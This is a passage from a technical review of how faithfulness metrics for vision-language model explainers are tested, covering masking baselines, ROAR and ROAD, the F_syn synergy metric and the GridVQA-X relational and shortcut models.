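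For Qwen2.5-VL, the image test hardly separates any explainer from the random one. Redundancy could explain this on RePOPE if the questions revealed the answers, but it is less convincing on MMStar, which Ky and colleagues chose because its questions require joint reasoning. A score near zero means only that the insertion and deletion areas are about equal, which can happen without flat curves and is what random rankings produce on average. The standard deviation across questions was between 0.07 and 0.11, so the curves can't all have been flat. The explainers may simply rank patches badly for this model, or the masks may be misaligned with the patches. Reporting v(both), v(text) and the two areas separately would help to show which.

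Lan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 could still answer yes/no questions with most image tokens removed, but not without the image, which is evidence against the idea that text is generally enough. Redundancy among the patches can therefore keep a deletion curve flat over many deletions, even when the question can't substitute for the picture.

The random explainer's text score of −0.633 for LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE suggests a problem in the experiment itself. Its text scores for the other eight combinations of model and dataset lie between −0.044 and 0.039. Random rankings should average about zero when both tests use the same baseline, however strangely the model reacts to masked words. One possible cause is that the experiment reused a single "random" order on questions that share a template, such as "Is there a person in the image?" Replacing this score with zero would raise the agreement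 on RePOPE only from 0.22 to 0.28, so it doesn't account for the low agreement.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more consistent rankings in a later comparison, *Tracing the Evidence*. They tested eight explainers on Qwen3-VL-8B, once by masking only the image and once by masking image and text together. Ranked by insertion minus deletion, 25 of the 28 pairs of explainers come out in the same order under both tests on MMStar, and 26 of 28 on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions. This doesn't refute Ky and colleagues, since both tests mask the image and should agree to some extent for that reason alone. But the image scores on MMStar ranged from 0.034 to 0.248, which shows that image tests can separate explainers on a recent model. Yuan and colleagues measured the likelihood of the model's whole written response, including its reasoning, which may depend on the picture more than a one-letter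 answer does.

### When both inputs are needed

In the AND model, testing the patches with the question intact works well, because the output can fall from 1 to 0 and a good ranking makes it fall early. Testing the words with the picture intact works equally well. Adding the two results is misleading, however, because the two drops of 1 sum to 2, while the joint gain is only 1.

Averaging over a dataset can hide this double counting. Suppose half the items behave like AND and half like OR. Removing the picture lowers the output by 1 on the AND items and by 0 on the OR items, an average of 0.5. Removing the text has the same effect. The two average drops sum to the joint gain of 1, as they would if every item were additive. But an explainer's average score depends entirely on the AND items, so it could highlight random patches on every OR item without lowering that score.

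Testing the picture without the question separates OR from Text-only, but it doesn't work for AND. Without the question, AND outputs 0 however many patches are inserted, so every explainer gets an insertion area of 0. No single way of handling the other modality works for both OR and AND.

Ranking patches and words together avoids this, but only if one considers insertion and deletion separately. Suppose the input has 196 patches and 12 words, and the output depends on one patch and one word. A correct explanation ranks both at the top, while a half-correct one ranks the patch first and the word last.

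| Model | Explanation | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Correct | 0.002 | 0.993 |
| AND | Half-correct | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| OR | Correct | 0.007 | 0.998 |
| OR | Half-correct | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Under AND, deleting the patch destroys the answer at once, so the deletion area is the same wherever the explanation ranks the word. Insertion reveals a word ranked too low, because the answer returns only once the word is restored. Under OR, restoring the patch brings the answer back at once, so only deletion shows that the explanation missed the word. A paper that reports only deletion can therefore miss an error in half of a synergistic explanation, and one that reports only insertion can miss an error in half of a redundant one.

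A joint ranking still needs patch scores and word scores in comparable units, and Yuan and colleagues use Shapley values to get them. They measure how much the log-probability of the response falls when they mask the image, the text or both, and split the drop from masking both into one Shapley value per modality. They then multiply every patch score by the same number, chosen so that the ratio of the image total to the text total equals the ratio of the two Shapley values. This scaling doesn't change how the patches rank relative to each other.

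Across the benchmarks, this rescaling improved the joint test only slightly, raising the average insertion area from 0.602 to 0.610 and lowering the deletion area from 0.200 to 0.187. It can also fail when the inputs conflict. If the text's Shapley value is negative and the image's is larger than the joint drop, the multiplier is negative and, as written, would reverse the order of the patches.

Items that need both inputs are also common in real data. On 38% of the mm-IMDb items in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, neither the film poster nor the plot summary alone reproduced the joint answer. Not all of these are cases of AND, because the answer was a set of genres that had to match exactly. If a model gets "comedy" from the poster and "crime" from the plot, the item would count as needing both, although the model only adds the two genres together.

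### Damage from the mask itself

A model can also fail on a masked input because its training data contained nothing similar. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new copies of the network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information a classifier needs, and the original network failed mainly because the damaged photographs were unlike its training data.

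Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explainer.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share, such as 10% or 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, five times over.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better ranking.

Hooker and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy began to fall almost immediately as features were removed, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features had gone and the informative ones started to be removed. Retraining also changed the results for popular explainers on photographs. With it, plain gradients,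 Integrated Gradients and a related method did no better than random rankings.

ROAR is a poor fit for redundant modalities because it evaluates a different model from the one being explained. When image and text each determine the label, removing the text makes the text-only model useless, but a new network trained without the text would learn to use the image and reach full accuracy. ROAR would therefore rate the text as unimportant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is removed. In effect, ROAR measures whether the remaining data can still predict the label, which is closer to Covert and colleagues' "universal" predictive power than to faithfulness to a given model. Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues' study needed 540 altered image datasets, and doing the same with a large vision-language model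 would be impractical for most researchers.

### Information in the shape of the mask

Retraining creates a further problem. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explainer highlights the object, so the test removes it and leaves a blank area. A retrained network can learn to answer correctly from the position of the blank area. Accuracy then stays high, so the good explainer gets a bad score.

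They express this using information about the class C. Let M be the mask and x′ the image after the gaps have been filled. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is the information the retrained network can use. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask. The third term cancels the second when the filled image does not reveal the mask. If every gap is plain black, the image fully reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and all the information in the mask affects the result.

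Rong and colleagues therefore fill each gap by interpolating from the surrounding pixels and adding a little noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. They call the test ROAD (remove and debias). With this filling, results with and without retraining were similar enough that they dropped retraining, which reduced computation by up to 99%. The rankings also depended much less on whether the test removed the most or least important pixels first.

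Rong and colleagues report that, for image classifiers with only one modality, changing the removal order could change an explainer's score from good to bad. They also cite earlier work that found "alarmingly low agreement" among such tests. So when image tests and text tests rank explainers differently, the cause may be redundancy between modalities, but it may also be instability within each test.

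ROAD does not carry over directly to multimodal models. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD's way of filling gaps depends on properties of images and so works only for vision. ROAD can fill in a missing pixel by averaging its neighbours because they tend to have similar colours, but averaging the words on either side of "left" does not produce a word. A language model could supply a plausible replacement, but if it uses the rest of the prompt, it may restore the information that the test was supposed to remove. Even on images, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are biased in favour of blurry heatmaps.

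### Dropping patches instead of covering them

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how models that haven't been retrained respond to covered patches. As they blacked out more 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton" whatever the photograph showed, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image covered, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the subject.

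This bias can leave a deletion test unable to distinguish a real explanation from a random one. Jain and colleagues ran a test on ResNet-50 using four explanations for each photograph: one made for that network, one for a copy with different random starting weights, one for a different type of network and one at random. Deleting patches in the order given by any of the four changed the predictions at roughly the same rate. The explanations also varied with the mask colour used to generate them. Across eight colours, the patches ranked most important overlapped little more than randomly chosen patches would.

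They repeated the test on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of tokens. They removed each patch by leaving out its token, so no mask colour could affect the prediction. Predictions now changed fastest when patches were removed according to the network's own explanation, followed by the explanation from its copy. The random explanation had little effect. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also discards tokens for this reason.

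Most vision-language models contain a vision transformer, so in principle one can delete part of an image by dropping its tokens. But this has to happen before the vision encoder spreads their information to other tokens, and not every model accepts an image with gaps. Deleting words is even harder. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deleting text tokens can itself make the input unusual, so many implementations substitute a baseline token to keep the length constant.

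### Current masking practice

Ky and colleagues mask text by replacing only the words of the user's question with padding tokens, leaving the instructions alone. They blur masked image patches instead of blacking them out, because plain black can be far from the model's normal inputs and cause erratic behaviour. Blurring keeps the picture's overall colours and lighting, which makes the masked image more natural but may also leave the answer visible. If the question is "What colour is the car?", a large red smudge may be enough to answer it, and the deletion curve will then stay flat even though the model used the right region.

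This makes it hard to interpret a model that keeps its answer when the picture is blurred. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites answers that survive total blurring as one sign that vision-language models neglect images. That explanation is plausible, since *Look on Demand* (2026) found that a model kept surprisingly high accuracy with no image. But only the second result rules out that the model used information left in the blurred image.

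Researchers also still mix baselines within one evaluation. *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains vision-language models as they generate text, starts its insertion test from a heavily blurred image but deletes pixels by replacing them with the dataset's average colour. With two baselines, a random ranking need not score zero, so the evaluation should include a random explainer to measure the no-skill score.

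Another approach is to avoid heavy masking. Baniecki and colleagues can do this by choosing a high p, so that random masks keep most patches and words. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) removes or restores only a small share of the image, to measure the effect before large masks and unnatural baselines dominate the result.

Light masking keeps inputs closer to the training data but can miss redundant evidence. Suppose that any one of five patches is enough for a model to recognize a dog. A perfect explanation ranks these five first, but a test that stops after removing four shows no effect. Detecting redundant evidence requires removing every copy, and if one copy is in the text, the test has to mask both modalities, which produces the inputs least like the training data. No setting of p avoids this conflict, so reporting results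 for light and heavy masks separately is more informative than combining them into one area under the curve.

Researchers can remove a whole modality without using a mask. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* withholds an input and deletes any mention of it from the task description, except in a driving task with a fixed set of cameras, where the prompt still names the missing views. A question with no picture is an ordinary input for most vision-language models, while a question with a grey rectangle is not. The change in wording could also affect the answer, so a careful comparison would run the shortened prompt with the picture present as well. This method gives usable values of v(image) and v(text), but it can't test a ranking of patches, because there is no natural way to ask a model about a photograph with one square missing.

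## Scoring synergy directly

When a model can answer from the question alone, removing image patches barely changes its output, so a deletion test on the image reveals little about the heatmap. Ky and colleagues propose measuring how the highlighted patches and words interact, rather than the effect of either alone, and call this measure synergistic faithfulness, or F_syn. Agarwal had already used that name for his keep and remove tests, but those tests don't subtract the separate effects from the joint effect.

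### How F_syn works

Let P be all the patches of the picture and W all the words of the question. The explainer ranks each set separately, and P_k and W_k are the top-ranked share k of each. Let v(A, B) be the probability of the answer when the model gets only the patches in A and the words in B. The calculation has three steps:

1. Remove the top patches, the top words, and both, and combine the outputs:
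   syn_del(k) = v(P without P_k, W without W_k) − v(P without P_k, W) − v(P, W without W_k) + v(P, W).
2. Start from a blurred picture and a masked question, add the same features, and combine the outputs:
   syn_ins(k) = v(P_k, W_k) − v(P_k, ∅) − v(∅, W_k) + v(∅, ∅).
3. Average both over k from 0 to 1, and take the mean of the two:
   F_syn = ½ ∫₀¹ [syn_ins(k) + syn_del(k)] dk.

Suppose the probability is 0.9 with everything present, 0.5 without the top fifth of the patches, 0.3 without the top fifth of the words, and 0.2 without either. Then syn_del is 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.3. The separate drops of 0.4 and 0.6 sum to more than the joint drop of 0.7. Under deletion, this indicates synergy, because removing either part alone already causes much of the joint drop.

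Each share k requires six runs of the model, and the full and empty inputs require one each, so K shares require 6K + 2 runs, or 62 runs for ten shares.

Both differences are zero at k = 0, and at k = 1 both equal the interaction between the whole picture and the whole question, whatever the explainer. Explainers can therefore differ only in how early they select the features that interact. The scores affect F_syn only through their order within each modality. An explainer could give the picture 1% or 99% of the credit, and its scores could sum to anything, without changing F_syn. So F_syn can't test whether attributions should sum to the joint gain.

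Ky and colleagues call this kind of difference a "Harsanyi dividend" regardless of which other inputs are present. A true dividend, such as those *INTER* (2025) uses to reduce hallucinations in vision-language models, is measured with everything outside the group masked. syn_ins fits this definition if one treats the selected patches and the selected words as two players. But syn_del keeps the rest of the input, so it also includes effects that depend on a third part of the input. In the earlier video example, where a model needs the pictures, the soundtrack and the question, the dividend of the pictures and the question is 0, but the difference is 1 when the soundtrack is present. True dividends add up to the full output, as *Diagnosing the Compositional Knowledge of Vision Language Models from a Game-Theoretic View* (2024) explains, but the average of syn_ins and syn_del is not a term in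 any such sum.

### One relevant patch and one relevant word

Ky and colleagues don't apply F_syn to toy models, but the results follow from the formulas. Suppose the picture has many patches and the question many words, but the output depends on only one of each. Each cell below gives the joint term minus the image and text terms, plus the fixed term, once the explainer has selected both the relevant patch and the relevant word.

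| Model | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 |
| AND | 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |
| OR | 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Text-only | 0 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 |

Every difference is zero until the selection contains both features, so F_syn is the interaction multiplied by the fraction of the range of k over which both are selected. A perfect explainer selects both almost immediately. A random explainer selects the patch and the word each with probability k, so it has both with probability k², which averages 1/3 over the range of k.

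| Model | Both ranked first | Random ranking | Patch first, word last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | +1 | +1/3 | 0 |
| OR | −1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Text-only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(In practice the perfect score is a little below 1, because a question of six words has no top 10%.)

F_syn works as intended for AND. For OR, however, it scores a random explainer above a perfect one, whereas one-modality tests can't distinguish the two. F_syn also gives its best possible score for OR to an explainer that ranks one of the two relevant features last. These results contradict Ky and colleagues' claim that the metric resolves the problem of redundancy.

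Their broader concern is with questions that a model can answer from the text alone (the Text-only case), where every explainer scores 0. This is an improvement because these questions no longer add noise to the comparison, but they also can't expose a bad explanation. A heatmap that marks the tennis racket in a picture the model ignored scores the same as one that ranks the patches at random, even though the first is misleading and is the one an auditor would most want to catch.

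Taking the absolute value for each item would correct the order for OR. It would not fix the zeros, and positive and negative interactions within one item could still cancel. Without that correction, averages over mixed data are hard to trust. If 60% of items behave like AND and 40% like OR, a perfect explainer averages 0.2, while one that is right on every AND item but ranks the relevant word last on every OR item averages 0.6.

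OR is probably uncommon in the benchmark that Ky and colleagues use, since a picture rarely determines the answer when the model can't see the question. The problem would be serious for a chart supplied with its table, or a scan supplied with a report describing it.

### Validation against a Shapley interaction index

Ky and colleagues check F_syn against the Shapley interaction index, which averages the same kind of difference over all possible backgrounds. Computing it for about 2,000 patches and tokens is impossible, so they reduce each input to eight players. One player is the explainer's top share of patches and another is its top share of words. They shuffle the remaining patches and words and divide them into six mixed groups, which are the other players. This leaves only 256 combinations, so they can calculate the index exactly.

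On 200 image-question pairs, the rank correlation between F_syn and this eight-player index was 0.92. F_syn took an average of 11 seconds per pair, while the index took 281. This is good evidence that F_syn is a faster substitute for the index.

The agreement follows partly from the definitions, though. With eight players, the index gives equal weight to each of seven background sizes, from zero to six other groups. The empty background gives exactly syn_ins(k) and the full background syn_del(k), the two terms that F_syn averages. These terms make up two sevenths of the index, and the experiment tests whether they approximate the other five sevenths well.

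Both measures also take the explainer's selection as given, without comparing it with the interactions of individual patches and words. If a heatmap misses the one patch that interacts with the word "racket", that patch ends up in a background group, and both measures show little interaction between the selected groups. The correlation was 0.90 even for random explanations, close to the 0.92 to 0.94 for the three real explainers. So the agreement doesn't depend on the quality of the explanation, and it can't show that a higher F_syn means a more faithful one.

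### The benchmark of explainers

Ky and colleagues then scored eight explainers and a random baseline on all of RePOPE, CVBench and MMStar, using the same three models as in their comparison of image and text rankings. AttnLRP, Rollout and Grad×Rollout are the attention-based methods, and TAM and LLaVA-CAM are recent methods designed for vision-language models. The table gives the average F_syn over all the data, with standard deviations across items in brackets, and the averages for each model on MMStar.

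| Explainer | All data | MMStar, Qwen2.5-VL | MMStar, LLaVA-1.5 | MMStar, InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 (0.13) | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.246 |
| Rollout | 0.101 (0.14) | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.249 |
| Grad×Rollout | 0.099 (0.13) | 0.068 | 0.066 | 0.276 |
| Input×Gradients | 0.090 (0.12) | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.219 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 (0.12) | 0.072 | 0.049 | 0.204 |
| GradCAM | 0.084 (0.11) | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.183 |
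| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 (0.11) | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.183 |
| TAM | 0.081 (0.11) | 0.068 | 0.048 | 0.221 |
| Random | 0.073 (0.10) | 0.068 | 0.046 | 0.172 |

Ky and colleagues conclude that attention-based methods are the most faithful. One of the three attention-based methods ranks first in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but the differences are small. AttnLRP beats random rankings by 0.029, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and Rollout by 0.001 less. The p-values are low mostly because there are many items. On RePOPE, even TAM's lead of 0.002 over random was significant at the 5% level.

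The random score helps show how much room there was for improvement. If interactions involve only one patch and one word at a time, a random explainer's expected score is a third of the interaction between the whole picture and the whole question. The random score of 0.073 then implies an average interaction of about 0.22. That would be the highest possible score if each answer depended on one patch and one word, and AttnLRP's score would be about a fifth of the way there from the random score. The real maximum is probably lower, because evidence usually covers several patches. Ky and colleagues could report the average interaction without extra computation, since they already compute it for F_syn at k = 1.

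To control for differences between models, datasets and items, they also fit a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each of these its own offset. They describe the resulting estimates as free of dataset bias, but for all eight explainers the estimates match the raw differences from random to three decimal places. This is expected when every explainer is scored on the same items, because the offsets cancel in any comparison between explainers. The regression mainly adds measures of uncertainty, and as specified it assumes that an explainer's advantage is the same for every model. The table suggests that the advantage varies. On MMStar, Grad×Rollout beats random by 0.104 with InternVL and not at all with Qwen2.5-VL. Even with thousands of questions, results from only three models can't show which explainer would do best on a fourth.

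Ky and colleagues also object that one-modality tests sometimes rank an explainer below random, and call F_syn the only stable measure. F_syn also ranks an explainer below random in 4 of 72 comparisons, including TAM with InternVL on RePOPE, though by at most 0.004.

### Why the newer explainers scored badly

TAM and LLaVA-CAM scored only 0.008 above random. Ky and colleagues suggest that these methods highlight whatever stands out in a picture. This makes the heatmaps look plausible and, they argue, inflates the methods' rank on image tests. In one example, the question is how many scarves are visible, and both methods highlight a bright red mat.

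The image scores in the same study don't support the second half of this account. With LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL, the two methods have negative image scores in 9 of 12 cases, which is worse than a random ranking should get. Qwen2.5-VL's image scores are all too close to zero to be informative. A simpler explanation is that the two methods ranked the patches badly and both tests detected it.

F_syn can't show which ranking is at fault, because the selection is complete only when it includes the later of the two relevant features. In the AND model, an explainer scores 0.5 if it ranks patches perfectly and words randomly, or the other way around.

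Some results may also depend on the implementation. Ky and colleagues rewrote or heavily adapted every explainer except TAM. For Integrated Gradients, they approximated the path with just five steps and used a black image as the baseline, while F_syn blurs the image. The Integrated Gradients score is therefore for a coarse version of the method that explains a somewhat different change in the output than the one F_syn measures.

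### Small open models and one-word answers

The benchmark covers models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The paper calls one of them InternVL-3.5, but its appendix lists a checkpoint of the older InternVL2. Ky and colleagues left out proprietary models because most of the explainers require access to a model's internals and F_syn requires the probability of the answer. They also left out methods that score pairs, such as MultiSHAP and Baniecki and colleagues' FIxLIP, because they take too much computation, so the synergy benchmark includes only explainers that give one score per input.

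All the answers were "yes", "no" or a letter. F_syn uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model writes 100 tokens and gives each a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and differences between such products are close to zero. Longer answers would need another scale, such as the logarithm.

The choice of scale matters for short answers too. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are −4 with neither input, −2 with either one alone and 0 with both, so the evidence from the two inputs adds up. The probabilities are then 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, which gives an interaction of 0.28. That is more than the average of 0.22 implied by the random scores, so F_syn can be positive even when the model only adds the evidence from each input.

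### Faithful to the output or to the interaction

Even when the interaction is real, ranking it first can misdescribe a decision. Suppose that in a 12-word question, five words each raise the output by 0.16 regardless of the picture, and a sixth raises it by 0.2, but only together with one patch. The sixth word's Shapley value is 0.1, since it shares the 0.2 with the patch. An explainer that ranks words by their Shapley values puts it sixth and scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, assuming it ranks the patch first. Moving the word to the top raises the explainer's score to 0.18 but makes the order a less accurate account of the output.

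F_syn is therefore better described as the amount of interaction among the features an explainer selects, which also depends on the model and the question. On MMStar, random rankings for InternVL score 0.172, more than twice the best score any explainer achieves with LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen2.5-VL. This does not make random explanations of InternVL more faithful than AttnLRP's explanations of the other two models. Scores are comparable only between explainers of the same model on the same items.

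A high score also doesn't show how a model combined its inputs, so on its own it can't verify that the model "genuinely" fused them, as Ky and colleagues want evaluations to do. Matching the words "red square" to red squares in a picture requires both inputs, even if the model ignores the rest of the question. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained a model to take this shortcut on questions about spatial relations. EMAP, Hessel and Lee's method for removing interactions, still attributed about 60% of the model's predictive power to interactions.

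### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* tests synergy and redundancy separately, so it doesn't count redundancy as negative synergy. It takes the 10% of features in each modality that an explainer ranks highest, forms pairs across the modalities and masks 5% of the pairs. It compares choosing these pairs at random, by synergy score and by redundancy score. All the pairs come from the same pool of important features, which is meant to isolate the effect of the pairing.

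| Dataset | No masking | Random pairs, synergy test | Most synergistic pairs | Random pairs, redundancy test | Most redundant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb (F1) | 0.679 | 0.570 | 0.560 | 0.614 | 0.593 |
| ENRICO (accuracy) | 0.548 | 0.514 | 0.480 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| MMHS150K (accuracy) | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.684 | 0.675 |

The chosen pairs did more damage than random pairs in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. The margins are modest: on MM-IMDb, random pairs caused about nine tenths of the drop that the most synergistic pairs did. Equal numbers of pairs can also contain different numbers of features, because pairs may share a patch or a word. The interaction results come from one trained model per dataset.

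The error measure that Baniecki and colleagues use for CLIP tests an explanation's predictions over random masks, and it works on all four toy models. The right single and pair scores have zero error in each, while an explanation that gives the picture half the credit in the Text-only model has a clear error. Unlike F_syn, this test depends on the size of the scores, because the prediction for the full input is a constant plus their sum. Attention weights would therefore have to be converted into units of the output first. Fitting pair scores to a large vision-language model takes a lot of compute, but checking an existing explanation does not. The 62 runs that F_syn needs would allow 62 random masks per item, which should be enough to compare explainers over a whole dataset.

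Saifullah and colleagues keep the established tests and adapt them to documents with text, layout and images. Across 17 metrics, they found moderate to strong agreement among several measures of faithfulness and complexity, and rejected two other metrics as unreliable. This agreement may not carry over to vision-language models, because the models they tested classify documents or label parts of them and write no free text. Occlusion, which masks one feature at a time, did best overall in their tests. Ky and colleagues did not include it, so we don't know how it would score on synergy.

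*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* offers a test that works on proprietary models because it needs only their answers. The test prompts a model to predict its answer to a different set of inputs, then supplies those inputs and compares the actual answer with the prediction. For example, a prediction that the answer would stay the same without the picture is correct if removing the picture leaves the answer unchanged. The test evaluates the model's statements about itself, so it can't grade a heatmap. The paper makes no claim about internal computation, and cites an argument by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests establish self-consistency, not faithfulness.

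## Testing explainers on models whose reasoning is known

Most of the tests so far judge an explanation by masking inputs, so any damage the mask does to the model also affects the result. Researchers can avoid this if they already know how a model reaches its answers, by comparing the explanation with what they know. For example, if a model never uses the image, a heatmap that assigns importance to the image is wrong, whatever its deletion curve.

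Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of model for this purpose. Researchers build glass-box models, such as the AND and OR models, by hand, so they know every step. Grey-box models learn in the usual way, but from data arranged so that only certain cues lead to the right answer. If such a model is always right, it is very probably using those cues, although its internal steps remain unknown.

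### GridVQA-X: two models with the same architecture

Belsare and colleagues built a pair of grey-box models for questions about grids of coloured shapes. A typical question is "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The red squares are the targets, and the blue circle is an anchor, an object that fixes where the targets must be. A question's depth is its number of anchors, from one to three. Each question asks for either a count or a yes/no answer, and the grid is either sparse or dense. "Mixed" questions name both the colour and the shape of each object. Some other questions have no spatial relation, such as "Is there any red circle?"

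The two models learned from different datasets. In the first, relational questions come with decoys, which are red squares outside the named region, so a model that counts every red square gets too high a number. When a question has several anchors, the generator also places decoys that satisfy all the conditions except one, so a model that skips that condition overcounts too. In the second, no red squares lie outside the named region, so a model can ignore the words "left of the blue circle" and always get the right answer by counting every red square.

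Belsare and colleagues trained the same architecture, MDETR, on each dataset, which produced a relational model and a shortcut model. Both models first learned to locate the objects a phrase refers to, and then to answer questions.

The shortcut model was right 100% of the time on its own data and 49% of the time on the relational model's data. The 49% is an average over very different kinds of question. Averaging the published results by kind gives this breakdown for the first dataset:

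| Questions | Shortcut model | Relational model |
|---|---|---|
| No spatial relation, one kind of object | 100% | 100% |
| Comparing the numbers of two kinds of object | 94% | 99.7% |
| Spatial relation, count | 11% | 100% |
| Spatial relation, yes/no | 53% | 100% |

On mixed counting questions of depth 2, the shortcut model scored 8% on sparse grids and 2% on dense ones. The yes/no result also fits the shortcut, because the decoys would make a model that ignores location answer "yes" nearly every time and be right about half the time. But low accuracy shows only that the model doesn't use the relations properly. A stricter check would test whether its wrong counts equal the total number of matching shapes.

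### What the heatmaps show

Belsare and colleagues scored each heatmap by the share of its total relevance that falls on the targets and anchors. The explainers included MultiSHAP, which scores pairs of patches and words, and a method from *MultiViz* (2022) that detects interactions with second derivatives. A second derivative measures how a small change in one input alters the output's sensitivity to another, and is zero everywhere if the model is additive.

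| Explainer | Relational model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| MultiViz | about 0.44 | about 0.44 |
| MultiSHAP | 0.616 | 0.689 |

These scores don't support Belsare and colleagues' conclusions that MultiViz can't detect the difference between the models and that MultiSHAP inherently favours the shortcut, because even a perfect explainer would score the same on both models. A perfect explanation of the relational model puts all its relevance on the targets and anchors, and scores 1. A perfect explanation of the shortcut model puts all its relevance on the matching shapes, which are exactly the targets in that model's own data, so it also scores 1.

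The MultiSHAP comparison also changes the model and the data together, since the published tables give results for each model on its own dataset. Questions about a single kind of object with no spatial relation help separate their effects. Both models answer all of these questions correctly, and the intended method is to count the matching shapes. MultiSHAP still averages 0.61 for the relational model and 0.68 for the shortcut model, nearly the same gap as overall. The gap is wider on relational questions (0.51 against 0.62), but only the relational model's grids contain decoys that can draw relevance away from the targets.

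A more informative test would run both models on the same grids with decoys and measure the relevance on the decoys. A correct explanation of the shortcut model would highlight the decoys. Belsare and colleagues include a third scenario, the shortcut model on the first dataset, which is a better basis for comparing explainers than the scores above.

MultiSHAP also highlighted decoys when it explained the relational model, which Belsare and colleagues take as proof that MultiSHAP can't apply a spatial constraint. They argue that altering a decoy never changes the answer, so any relevance on a decoy is an error. This is true when the question is complete, but MultiSHAP masks about half of the words at a time. Without the words "left of the blue circle", the question becomes "How many red squares are there?", and the relational model may then count the decoys as well. If it does, the relevance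 on decoys correctly describes how the model behaves on masked questions, though it is a poor guide to how the model answers the full one.

The size of the reference area also affects the score. MultiSHAP averages 0.67 on counting questions and 0.41 on yes/no questions. Belsare and colleagues attribute the drop to decoys that outweigh a single true target, but some of it occurs because even a uniform heatmap puts less of its relevance on a smaller area. Comparing each score with that of a uniform heatmap would correct for this.

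The clearest failure is on a second measure, the overlap between the highlighted area and the relevant objects divided by their combined area. *MultiViz* scored about 0.10 or less on every kind of question, for both models. DIME, which separates the effects of single modalities from their interactions, scored around 0.20. MultiSHAP mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so it at least finds objects, even if it includes the wrong ones.

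### Interaction is not the same as intended reasoning

Belsare and colleagues say that EMAP "hallucinates synergy" when it attributes about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction. They argue that masking either modality harms the shortcut and that EMAP wrongly counts this as deeper reasoning. But EMAP averages outputs over re-paired images and texts, and doesn't mask anything. Their main text also wrongly describes EMAP as a search for the smallest adversarial change that flips a prediction, though their appendix correctly describes it as the additive projection that Hessel and Lee introduced. The reported scores are interaction shares, so the error is probably only in the description.

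The high score may well be right, because the question names what to count and the image contains the things to be counted. Take a model that counts matching shapes and never considers their positions:

| Question | Image with 1 red square and 3 blue circles | Image with 3 red squares and 1 blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| How many red squares? | 1 | 3 |
| How many blue circles? | 3 | 1 |

Each row, each column and the whole table average 2, so EMAP's additive prediction is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 in every cell, which is always wrong. All the variation in the answers comes from the combination of question and image, so an interaction score of 100% would be correct for this model.

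Hessel and Lee use questions about the number of objects of a given type as an example of cross-modal reasoning. They also say that EMAP can reveal no more than model comparisons can about the type of reasoning a task requires. Belsare and colleagues call the shortcut "cross-modal" in most of their paper, but "unimodal" where they report the accuracy check. If the shortcut were unimodal, a score of 60% would indeed be a mistake.

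Shortcuts of this kind also occur in ordinary data. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) searched VQA 2.0 for simple rules that predict the answer from words and visual elements occurring together. It then tested models on examples where these rules give the wrong answer, and even the best models of the time did poorly. A model that follows such a rule combines the image and the question but does not reason as its designers intended.

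Whether the modalities interact and whether the model reasons as intended are therefore separate questions, and they need different tests. In GridVQA-X, simple changes to the input can answer the second one:

| Test on a counting question | Relational model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer depend on image and question together? | Yes | Yes |
| Can replacing "left" with "right" change the answer? | Yes | No |
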